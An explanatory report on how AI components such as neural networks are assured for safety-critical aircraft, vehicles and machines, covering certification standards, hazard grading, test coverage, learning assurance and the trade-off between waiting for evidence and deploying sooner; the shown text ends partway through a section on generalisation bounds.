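# Assuring AI in safety-critical engineered systems, and the alternative ways of developing it

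## Why AI in aircraft, vehicles and machines needs stronger evidence than consumer AI

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, industrial presses and railway signals. Their makers have to show that they are safe before anyone relies on them. Over several decades, engineers and regulators have built up standards for the evidence this requires, based on machines and software that people specify in advance. Engineers now want to use artificial intelligence in these systems, mostly neural networks. A neural network used this way is called a learned component because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

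Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a familiar example. A camera, often with radar, monitors the road ahead. Software predicts whether the car will crash, and the car brakes if the driver does nothing. In many designs, a neural network identifies the vehicles and pedestrians in the camera image. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) describes the conditions US regulators have in mind: braking at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian, better performance in the dark, and a warning when the system malfunctions.

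A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions, such as a car closing on a pedestrian while its driver is not braking. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a safety function against that hazard, which means it must work correctly to keep the risk acceptable. It also creates another hazard, because the lorry behind may hit a car that brakes hard for a shadow on a motorway. Engineers therefore cannot make the network safe just by making it brake more readily.

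Any claim about automatic emergency braking (AEB) holds only within an operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as speed, lighting, weather and road type. Assurance means both justified confidence that the system is safe enough in those conditions and the work that produces that confidence. Certification is narrower than assurance. It is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product or process meets stated requirements.

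Assurance includes verification, which compares the system with its requirements, and validation, which compares the requirements with what people need. Suppose a carmaker requires its network to detect standing adults at 40 metres in daylight, and tests confirm that it does. The network passes verification, but the requirement is wrong because it leaves out children and wheelchair users, who also cross roads. More testing against that requirement won't reveal the mistake. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) apply a framework, supported by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that makes much the same distinction using the terms "intent" and "correctness". The framework also requires "innocuity", which means that nothing in the implementation beyond the intended behaviour may have an unacceptable effect.

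A learned component makes all three harder to establish. Training data partly serve as the specification, so a gap in the data is a mistake about intent, and if the engineers draw their test images from the same collection, the tests will have the same gap. Innocuity is harder to establish because nobody can identify which weights in a network the intended behaviour does not need.

### How a chatbot, an enterprise tool and a flight control reach their users

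A company can usually decide for itself to release a chatbot after its own tests, then fix faults as users report them. An enterprise tool, such as one that scores bids for a government contract, goes through procurement and perhaps a trial, and the customer decides how much weight to give the scores. An aviation authority must accept the evidence for a flight-control function before it can be used on passenger flights. Luettig and colleagues link the wide use of AI in retail and entertainment to the fact that failures there are not catastrophic. The stakes are higher in finance, where a false alarm in fraud detection can be expensive but threatens nobody's life. When they wrote in 2024, commercial aircraft had no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

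Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice on a tax form mostly bears the consequences alone, and an agency that uses a poor tool to score bids shares the harm with the bidders it misjudges. A pedestrian in front of a car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) did not choose the car or agree to the risk. Liability differs in roughly the same way. Suppliers of consumer AI publish terms of use that warn of errors and try to limit their liability, and business customers negotiate liability by contract. A carmaker has no contract with the pedestrian, but injured people can sue it under product-liability law, though what they must prove varies by country.

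Safety-critical systems can also leave people too little time to catch an AI's mistakes. A reader can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, and a procurement officer can reread the bids. But a car at 45 mph covers 20 metres a second, so if a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, there is only a second and a half to react and brake. AEB is meant for moments when the driver has already missed the danger, so the driver can't be relied on to catch what AEB misses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that they should ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. A collision also can't be reversed, whereas a bank can unblock a payment and a losing bidder can appeal.

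A fault in a learned component also affects every vehicle that uses it. Brake pads wear out one car at a time, but a network that fails to recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night fails in every car that carries it. Engineers call this a systematic failure. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2023) defines such a failure as one that has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. Chatbot faults are also systematic, and thousands of people may get the same wrong answer in a day, but the supplier can often replace the model the same day.

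Designers protect an aircraft against a broken part by adding a spare, but adding a second copy of a neural network does not help because it fails on the same inputs as the first. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, multiple failures count as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic.

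Consumer AI can also cause harm, and the same model can be safety-critical in one use but not in another. Luettig and colleagues built ADIMA, a system in which a small neural network uses electrical measurements to identify devices connected to an aircraft's computer. Confusing one colour of light with another has no safety effect, but if the network mistakes another device for a light and the system then operates that device, a fire could follow. They class that failure as catastrophic. The FAA applies similar reasoning to whole systems. Makers of passenger entertainment equipment need only show that it cannot endanger the aircraft or the people in it, for instance by catching fire.

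### Where the one-in-a-billion target comes from

Aviation's strictest requirement applies to catastrophic failure conditions, which would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

The FAA traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated, roughly, that the design of aircraft systems accounted for 10 percent of those accidents, which left one per ten million hours as the most they would accept from all system causes together. To check a total like that, they would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, a task they recognised as impractical.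 So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

None of the three inputs is a precise measurement. In *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, the Joint Aviation Authorities, then the European regulators' common body, say they assume the last one, the hundred conditions, "arbitrarily". An aircraft with a thousand such conditions, each just inside its limit, would return to one severe accident per million hours from its systems alone. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed with it, and with the qualitative rules around it, have proved acceptably safe in service. It also says the values are not accident-rate goals.

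The target also applies only to hazards that engineers can treat statistically, such as parts that break at known rates. A design mistake has no such failure rate. The FAA deals with these mistakes through development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. How much of this work a function needs depends on its integrity level, a grade that in aviation reflects how severe the effects of a failure could be. A network's misreadings are mostly more like design mistakes than part failures. Engineers can look up the failure rate of a hydraulic pump, but not how often a network will mistake a taxiway for a runway. The usual methods for finding design errors work down from written requirements, which EASA notes may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

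Consumer AI products can be acceptable with error rates far too high for safety-critical systems. A chatbot that answers 99 percent of questions correctly gives a user who asks ten questions an hour about one wrong answer every ten hours. That is a hundred million times the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The aviation figure counts only catastrophes, whereas most wrong chatbot answers hurt nobody, but the gap shows why an accuracy score good enough for a consumer product is weak evidence for a safety function. An automatic emergency braking (AEB) network that processes 30 images a second makes 108,000 judgements an hour, and at 99.9 percent accuracy about 108 of them are wrong. Software that follows an object over several images will discard many isolated errors. However, errors with a lasting cause, such as a low sun or an unusual coat, persist from one image to the next, so engineers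 cannot calculate the chance of repeated errors just by multiplying the error rates for single images.

### Three roles for AI in a safety-critical design

How much of this burden falls on the AI depends on where designers put it. ISO/IEC distinguish three roles:

- AI can work inside a safety function, as when a network identifies a pedestrian and AEB brakes on the strength of that.
- AI can control equipment that a conventional safety function protects. A learned controller moves a robot arm, say, and a light curtain with simple electronics stops the arm when somebody reaches in.
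- Engineers can use AI as a tool for designing a safety function, for example to write braking code or propose tests, and the finished product need not contain any AI.

ISO/IEC also sketch a finer scale of usage levels, which the table applies to a car.

| Level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A network triggers the brakes |
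| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network diagnoses a failing radar |
| B1 | In development only; the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the braking logic |
| B2 | In development only; no automated decisions by the function | An AI tool helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Learned driving software sets the following distance |
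| D | Outside the safety function and sealed off from it | A voice assistant runs in its own partition |

Level C is easy to overlook. Driving software that follows other vehicles too closely will trigger the emergency brake more often. A brake that fails once in ten thousand uses will then fail more often per year, even though the brake itself hasn't changed.

The evidence required depends largely on the role designers give the AI. If it is part of a safety function, they have to justify the network itself, and ISO/IEC observed in 2023 that mature functional-safety standards did not yet deal with AI and that some prohibited it. If designers put a conventional safeguard around the AI, much of the evidence can concern the safeguard instead, provided that it can detect the danger without the AI's help and that the equipment has a safe state to go to. An aircraft in flight, unlike a robot arm,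 cannot stop where it is. If designers use AI as a design tool, somebody must either check its output or show that the tool can be trusted. EASA says a tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it can be trusted, if others fully and independently verify its output.

General-purpose models, which are trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, are the least suited to safety functions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the assurance methods of aerospace, rail and nuclear engineering do not carry over to them. Developers find out what such a model can do after training it, whereas aircraft designers specify a system's functions before building it. Evaluators often have no agreed correct answer to test against, so they instead show that the model is no worse than what it replaces. An outside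 supplier may also update the model outside the control of the company that built it into a product, so that the version in use is no longer the one the engineers examined.

### The cost of waiting

Gathering evidence takes time, and where present practice kills people, deaths continue in the meantime. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, made the best-known attempt to estimate the effect of waiting, by modelling road deaths under different release policies for automated cars. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) argue that the cars' safety on the day of release matters less than it appears to, because it will change and the effects may be much larger in the long term. Their model therefore accounts for how fast buyers switch to automated cars, how fast those cars improve,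 how much people drive and whether ordinary cars get safer too.

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* used 500 scenarios to compare policies for when to allow automated cars on sale. One policy allowed them once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the stricter ones waited for 75 or 90 percent. The report found that waiting did not lead to fewer long-term deaths in any scenario. At best the totals were comparable, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

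RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of its scenarios in detail. In the first, self-driving cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, account for 80 percent of US miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040, spread faster, and save 580,000 lives by 2070. The cars in the first scenario improve over time and are about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before any go on sale in the second.

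That gap comes from an assumption that cars improve mainly by driving a great many miles on public roads. If they improved as quickly without wide release, waiting would cost little. Kalra and Groves considered the possibility and found it implausible, but simulation and small supervised fleets could supply some of the same experience, and how much is an empirical matter that the model cannot settle. The 2020 launch date has also passed, so the totals illustrate a mechanism and are no longer a forecast. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.)

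The more serious reply is that the study compares levels of safety, while assurance is largely about knowing what the level is. A policy of releasing cars once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers works only if someone can tell that they are. Kalra said in 2017 that there was no accepted way to do so, and Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) found no standard way even to define safety, for automated vehicles or for transport in general. The permissive policy is also harder to apply than a stricter one, because a small advantage over human drivers takes more data to establish than a large one. A car that its maker believes to be 10 percent safer may be 10 percent more dangerous, and early release then causes additional deaths until someone notices. The benchmark is also low, because the average driver's record includes drunk and distracted driving.

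Kalra herself also warned that public anger over a crash by even a relatively safe automated car could halt the industry and so cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right threshold lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The argument is also weaker for airliners than for cars, because airliners already have very few fatal accidents. A new function can therefore prevent fewer deaths, and it could worsen a good safety record.

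The same dispute has now arisen over AEB. In late November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, proposed to move the deadline for fitting more capable systems to new cars from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had progressed less than expected and that carmakers needed the time to make it reliable. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted by Perez, called the move "an unnecessary delay" and found it odd from a department that is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which themselves depend on automatic braking. Carmakers can fit the more capable systems before the deadline, so the postponement will lead to more deaths only to the extent that they spend the two extra years selling weaker ones.

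## How certification standards turn a hazard into required evidence

Safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial machinery require much the same steps. Engineers identify the hazards, grade them and write requirements to control them. They then design, code and test the system against those requirements, and keep records that link each step to the one before. A hazard's grade determines how much of this work needs evidence and how strict the evidence must be.

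In aviation, ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft systems, ARP4761A covers safety assessment, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers electronic hardware. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds advice on applying ARP4754B. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions in industry, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles.

### Following one function from hazard to code

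*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and on each wing photograph the runway. A neural network behind each camera estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. Conventional software in the flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

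In a functional hazard assessment, safety engineers work out what would happen in each phase of flight if a function stopped working or went wrong without anyone noticing. Paul and colleagues began their analysis with one and rated both the loss of steering and incorrect steering during landing as catastrophic, so the steering function needs design assurance level (DAL) A, the highest of aviation's five grades.

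One of the resulting requirements concerns the conventional software. The flight management system must announce a failure when the estimates from all three networks disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. A software team working to DO-178C would develop that requirement roughly as follows:

1. High-level requirements define "disagree": two estimates disagree when they differ by more than a stated tolerance.
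2. Low-level requirements describe the logic in enough detail to code. A counter goes up by one in every cycle in which all three pairs of estimates disagree, and otherwise returns to zero. At 10 it triggers the warning.
3. Programmers write the code, and reviewers compare it with the low-level requirements.
4. Testers work out cases from the requirements. Nine cycles of disagreement must produce no warning, and ten must produce one. Nine cycles, a moment of agreement and one more cycle must produce none.
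5. Traceability records link each piece of code and each test to a requirement, and each requirement to the one above it.

These records reveal missing functions, where a requirement has no code attached, and code with no requirement attached, which may do something nobody asked for. Some low-level requirements, called derived requirements, have no parent because they come from a design choice, such as the value the counter takes after a power cut. Engineers send these back to the safety team in case the choice has created a new hazard.

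Later steps cannot make up for a mistake in the hazard assessment. When the warning sounds, the flight management system no longer has reliable estimates, so incorrect steering has become a loss of steering, which is also catastrophic. The aircraft therefore needs another way to steer, and tests of the counter would never reveal that need.

### How much evidence each grade requires

DO-178C sets objectives, such as showing that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. At the higher software levels, someone other than the developer must satisfy many of these objectives.

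| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | Of which independent | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³, for reference only | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | 0 | None |

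The number of objectives increases most between levels D and C. Luettig and colleagues explain that developers at level D may need to assure only the high-level requirements, while from level C upwards the objectives also cover the detailed design.

ARP4754B allows designers to use lower levels for independent components that back each other up. For example, if a catastrophe can happen only when two independent components both fail, each may be developed to level B. Luettig and colleagues question whether this can work for learned components, because there is no proof that two networks will fail independently.

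IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates. A light curtain on a press may have to stop the machine many times a shift, so engineers judge it by its dangerous failures per hour. An emergency shutdown valve may be needed once in several years, so they judge it by the probability that it fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
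|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers can calculate these figures for hardware that breaks at random. For software, IEC 61508 instead lists techniques and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each level. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

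### Rating an unintended emergency stop

Under ISO 26262, the grade depends on three judgements about a hazard in a particular driving situation. Suppose a fault makes automatic emergency braking (AEB) brake fully on a motorway with nothing ahead and a lorry behind.

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that may well be fatal. A lorry hitting a much slower car is S3.
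- Exposure runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for those that take up more than 10 percent of driving time. Motorway driving is E4.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99 percent of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90 percent could. The car's driver has almost no time to cancel the braking and the lorry driver has little time to react, so this is C3.

The standard gives the grade in a table, but adding the three numbers produces the same result. A total of 10 is automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest, while 9 is ASIL C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Unintended full braking scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it is ASIL D.

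Another team could reasonably reach a different grade. If it counted only the time spent with a vehicle close behind, and estimated that at 5 percent of driving, exposure would fall to E3 and the grade to ASIL C. If it also expected more than 90 percent of following drivers to brake in time, the grade would fall to ASIL B. But a carmaker cannot lower the grade by promising to add a monitor, because the analysis must exclude safety mechanisms inside the system under assessment.

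The grade then applies to a safety goal, such as preventing unintended full braking, and to the requirements that engineers derive from it. At ASIL D, random hardware failures that violate the goal must occur less than once in 100 million hours. ISO 26262 covers braking caused by a malfunction, while ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover braking without one, such as when a network brakes for a shadow.

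### What structural coverage measures

Structural coverage is the share of the code's structure that the tests have exercised. Engineers write tests from the requirements and use structural coverage to check those tests. If some code never runs during testing, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary.

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. DO-178C requires MC/DC at level A, and ISO 26262 highly recommends it at ASIL D.

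In the runway warning, for example, the counter goes up only if all three pairs of estimates disagree: left and nose, nose and right, and left and right. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Left and nose disagree | Nose and right disagree | Left and right disagree | Counter goes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
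| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Tests 2, 3 and 4 each change one condition from test 1, and each changes the result. If a programmer had joined the last condition with "or" instead of "and", the faulty code would still pass a test with all three conditions true and another with all three false, which together achieve decision coverage. It would fail test 2, because the counter would go up when it should not. The difference between the number of tests needed for MC/DC and for exhaustive testing grows quickly as conditions are added. A decision with 20 conditions needs about 21 tests for MC/DC, but more than a million to try every combination.

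### Where a trained network breaks the chain

In April 2021, SAE International and EUROCAE, which develop aviation standards together, published a "statement of concerns" about AI, titled *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. It compares the existing standards for systems, software and hardware with the usual way of developing machine learning. Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the statement found those standards inadequate for certifying safety-critical AI.

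SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) identifies three assumptions in existing standards that machine learning does not meet. The standards assume that engineers work from knowledge expressed in requirements and models, but machine learning works from data. They assume a design that people can understand and audit, which a complex network does not provide. They also assume that source code traces to functional requirements, but the detailed design produced by training does not. The presentation also describes a draft process for trained models, with a first issue limited to functions up to level C.

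The early steps in turning a hazard into required evidence still largely apply to trained networks. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, accepts that engineers can use the existing method to assign an assurance level to a trained network. Finding all the ways the network could fail is harder, because engineers may not be able to identify some abnormal behaviour in advance. Paul and colleagues count a wrong answer to an unfamiliar image as a failure condition, even though engineers expect any network to give some wrong answers.

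The difficulty becomes serious when requirements are written. Paul and colleagues require the network to calculate the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline when it receives a suitable image. This requirement is easy to write, but nobody can list the suitable images. The network they studied receives images of only 8 by 16 pixels. If each pixel could take 256 shades, there would be about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, and no written rule separates those that show a runway from the rest.

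The training data therefore determine behaviour that the requirements leave unspecified. The network learned from 179,327 flight-simulator images of a single runway. On test images, its mean squared error was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other three lighting conditions. The sample requirement gives no accuracy figure, so engineers cannot use it to judge whether the night result is acceptable. At the lowest level, Paul and colleagues require the training data to include all known variations that could affect the network's output. This requirement applies to the data rather than the network's behaviour, and it does not cover variations that the engineers do not know about.

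Engineers can trace the code that runs this network to a description of the network, including its weights, but they cannot trace the weights to the need to stay on the runway. Although the network is tiny, with about 2,300 weights and other adjustable numbers, nobody can identify which ones handle night landings. In a conventional design, an engineer can explain how each lower-level requirement follows from a higher one, but the FAA concludes that for trained networks "those links are broken".

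Code coverage is easy to achieve for a network, so engineers learn little from it. The code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so a single image can run nearly every statement. A network with random weights would score as well as a trained one, because both run the same code. Some researchers have counted active neurons instead of lines of code, but Luettig and colleagues report that studies have found this does not cover behaviour in the same way.

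Ordinary tests also support weaker conclusions about a trained model than about conventional code. If the runway warning works after 10 cycles of disagreement, a reviewer can read the code and see that it will work after 11. A model's correct answer for one image gives no such reason to expect a correct answer for the next. Luettig and colleagues saw this with ADIMA, their system for identifying devices connected to an aircraft's computer. Its classifier made no errors on its training and validation data, which came from lights of four colours. When they connected motors, or nothing at all, the classifier still output a colour every time, usually with 100 percent confidence.

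### Does a rigorous process show that failures are rare?

Critics of these standards object that a careful process is only indirect evidence of a safe product. The probability calculations leave out design mistakes, so a figure of 10⁻⁹ for the whole system holds only if the process has removed the software errors that matter. The tolerable rate for a catastrophic failure (level A) is a hundred times lower than for a hazardous one (level B). Level A adds two objectives to level B, requires independent checks for 12 more and requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Nobody has shown that these additions make software a hundred times less likely to fail.

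Defenders of certification standards point to aviation's service history. Airliners have relied on software developed under these standards for decades, and accidents caused by code that did not meet its requirements are very rare. The FAA attributes aviation's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and the management of risks in service.

That record is good evidence that the whole system works, but it does not show how much the software process contributes. Aircraft also have redundant equipment, trained pilots and regular maintenance, and there is no comparable fleet built without the process. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show what the process can miss. In both crashes, the software behaved as its requirements specified, repeatedly pushing the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.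 Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly, so it rated an unintended activation in normal flight as only "major", and careful coding and testing did not correct that mistake.

The defence is also much weaker for neural networks. If the link between process and safety rests on experience rather than calculation, it holds for the kind of software that provided the experience. That software had readable designs and traceable code, which trained networks lack.

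### Arguing from properties instead of a list of tasks

The Overarching Properties are an attempt to state the purpose of all the objectives. They came from FAA-sponsored workshops to condense the existing software and hardware objectives into a small set. The three properties are intent, correctness and innocuity, which Luettig and colleagues applied to ADIMA. Daw and Holloway define the scope of each in *From Skepticism to Understanding*. Intent concerns whether the requirements are right, and includes the needs identified by the safety assessment and the regulations. Correctness concerns whether the product meets the requirements, and must hold under all known normal and abnormal operating conditions. Innocuity fails if any part of the product that the requirements do not call for could undermine the safety assessment.

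A developer, called the applicant, argues that the product has all three properties and must support each premise of the argument with evidence. The applicant need not show, for instance, that every low-level requirement traces upwards if other evidence serves the same purpose. Daw and Holloway explain that the applicant must still define a process and follow it, and that the evidence for intent must suit the assurance level. The working group behind the properties tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has them, but gave up after case studies in 2018 showed that such criteria were deficient.

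Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, applied the properties to a backup power supply for a flight recorder. Two networks estimate its battery's condition, and a failure would have minor effects at worst, so it is level D. The engineers trained the network that estimates charge on data from one battery and tested it on three others. They borrowed from DO-178C's level D objectives to decide how much evidence each premise needed, but they wanted later work to remove that dependence.

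Their argument for correctness needs test data that adequately represent the operating conditions, which they concede may be impossible to guarantee where conditions such as temperature vary continuously. They argue for innocuity indirectly, since nobody can pick out the unneeded parts of a network. Engineers list every way the network could contribute to a hazard and write requirements to deal with each one. If the network meets those requirements, no part of it can do unacceptable harm.

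The conclusion depends on how good the list is, and also on correctness, since it assumes that the network meets its requirements. Daw and Holloway later wrote that the battery work had established innocuity but had not fully established intent or correctness, because of doubts about how representative the data were. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 argument, in which innocuity requires correctness.

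Other case studies had similar problems. Luettig and colleagues could not show that they had identified every relevant operating condition or tested enough. During temperature tests, they found a different type of green light that behaved electrically like a blue one. The network misidentified it, and a second network meant to detect unfamiliar devices failed to flag it. In *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025) applied the properties to three machine-learning systems and found that the strategies differed with the technology and its use. An argument accepted for one product may therefore be of limited help with another.

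In the level A runway system, Paul and colleagues had to change the innocuity argument itself. A network that misreads a clear image cannot detect its own mistake, so they allowed other parts of the aircraft to handle it. The flight management system therefore compares three estimates, but it cannot detect a mistake that all three networks make. Paul and colleagues also did not resolve how to estimate a network's probability of failure or how to test whether data are representative.

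The Overarching Properties have helped engineers find these gaps, but they do not supply the missing evidence, and they are not yet an established route to approval. Paul and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the FAA and NASA were still considering them as the basis for an alternative to the existing standards. The FAA published their report, but it is not FAA policy. Applicants can propose this kind of argument for a particular project, but the authority must first agree to the method, and Luettig and colleagues warn that applicants cannot be certain it will.

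## How aviation assures a trained model

Engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, so aviation authorities want much of the evidence to come from the data and the training. EASA calls the work that produces this evidence learning assurance. It is meant to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The model must also meet its requirements, work on data it has not seen and remain reliable when its inputs are disturbed. Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) describes this work. It is not binding, but companies can use it to prepare for an approval.

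The work follows a W-shaped process, which EASA developed with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes vision systems for aircraft. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. The W joins two Vs. In the first, engineers specify, train and verify the model on ordinary computers, and in the second they put it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again. The process covers the model and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. The existing standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft.

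### From operating domain to tested model

Suppose a company wants to sell a camera system that spots other aircraft and alerts the pilot of a small plane. The table shows what each step would need and what evidence it would produce.

| Step | What goes in | Evidence that comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | A description of how pilots will use the system, and where | A reviewed list of conditions, with their ranges and how they depend on each other |
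| Data requirements | The operating domain and the safety requirements | Written requirements for the data's accuracy, origin, labels, coverage and independence |
| Collection and labelling | Flight recordings, synthetic images and labelling rules | Separate training, validation and test sets, with records of where each image came from |
| Training | The training and validation sets, and the chosen type of model | Training curves, validation results and evidence that training is repeatable |
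| Verification of the trained model | The test set, plus disturbed and unusual inputs | Measured performance, limits on errors with new data, and a full description of the model |
| Conversion to the target hardware | The model description and the limits of the aircraft's computer | An executable model and a record of every change |
| Verification of the implemented model | The executable model, the test set and the target hardware | Test results on the hardware and a comparison with the trained model |

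Engineers define the operating domain at two levels. For the whole system, they list conditions such as altitude, weather and time of day. For the model, they add conditions that affect the camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The model's ranges can be narrower than the system's. If the aircraft may fly in snow but the model is not designed for it, for example, the system has to detect the snow and deal with the loss of alerts.

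EASA does not prescribe a way to find all the relevant conditions. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) proposed a method and tried it on a collision-avoidance system, producing a more detailed operating domain than earlier work on the same application. But a condition that nobody thinks of will still be missing from every later step. For example, if the list of conditions leaves out the colour of other aircraft, nobody will check whether the data include dark aircraft against dark hills.

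The data requirements turn this list into criteria engineers can check. Requiring data to be "representative" is of little use until engineers decide how to measure that. The requirements might specify that labels be accurate to within two pixels, and that test images come from flights that supplied no training images. EASA expects stricter separation between training and test data for more critical functions, and may allow some shared data for less critical ones.

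Engineers can measure coverage by dividing each condition into ranges and counting the images in every combination of ranges. Six conditions with ten ranges each give a million combinations, so a million images would average one per combination. Real flights also cluster in ordinary weather, which leaves many combinations empty. Engineers can fill the gaps with altered or synthetic images, but the network may then learn features of the simulator that do not appear in real flight.

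Good coverage can also conflict with representativeness, which requires conditions to appear about as often in the data as in service. Adding thousands of images of a rare condition improves coverage but overrepresents that condition. EASA accepts that engineers will have to judge completeness case by case, with much expert opinion, and that nobody can codify every possible image background.

Labelling errors are especially troublesome because they can affect both training and testing. If the people labelling images overlook distant aircraft, the network learns to ignore those aircraft. If the same people label the test set, the network's misses will count as correct answers. Cleaning the data can also remove examples of rare but real hazards because they look like outliers.

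Before training, engineers choose the type of network, the measure of error that training will reduce and the performance they will accept. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare versions. A network that is too complex for its data may fit accidental details of the training images and do badly on others. EASA wants evidence that repeated training gives consistent results, and it does not accept models that continue to learn in service.

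Engineers then measure the model's performance on the test set. They also test it with sensor noise, adverse weather such as fog, images from outside the operating domain, and images constructed to fool the network. EASA expects mathematical proof to help with some of this work, although current methods mostly cover small regions around individual inputs. If the model fails, the engineers go back to the data or the training. But once they have used the test results to improve the model, the test set is no longer independent and they may need a new one. For an airborne camera, that can mean more flights, so engineers may be tempted to reuse the old images.

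### What a good test result guarantees

EASA requires developers to give "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the model may perform on new data than it did in development. One approach uses the training data and a measure of the model's complexity. EASA gives this example:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N]

Here N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The term d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit. With a d of one million and a million training images, the gap could be as large as 83 percentage points. Reducing that limit to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

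For now, developers can calculate a bound from a large test set instead. This avoids the problem of complexity because the model is already fixed when it meets the test images. A simple version, based on a result called Hoeffding's inequality, is:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √[ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n]

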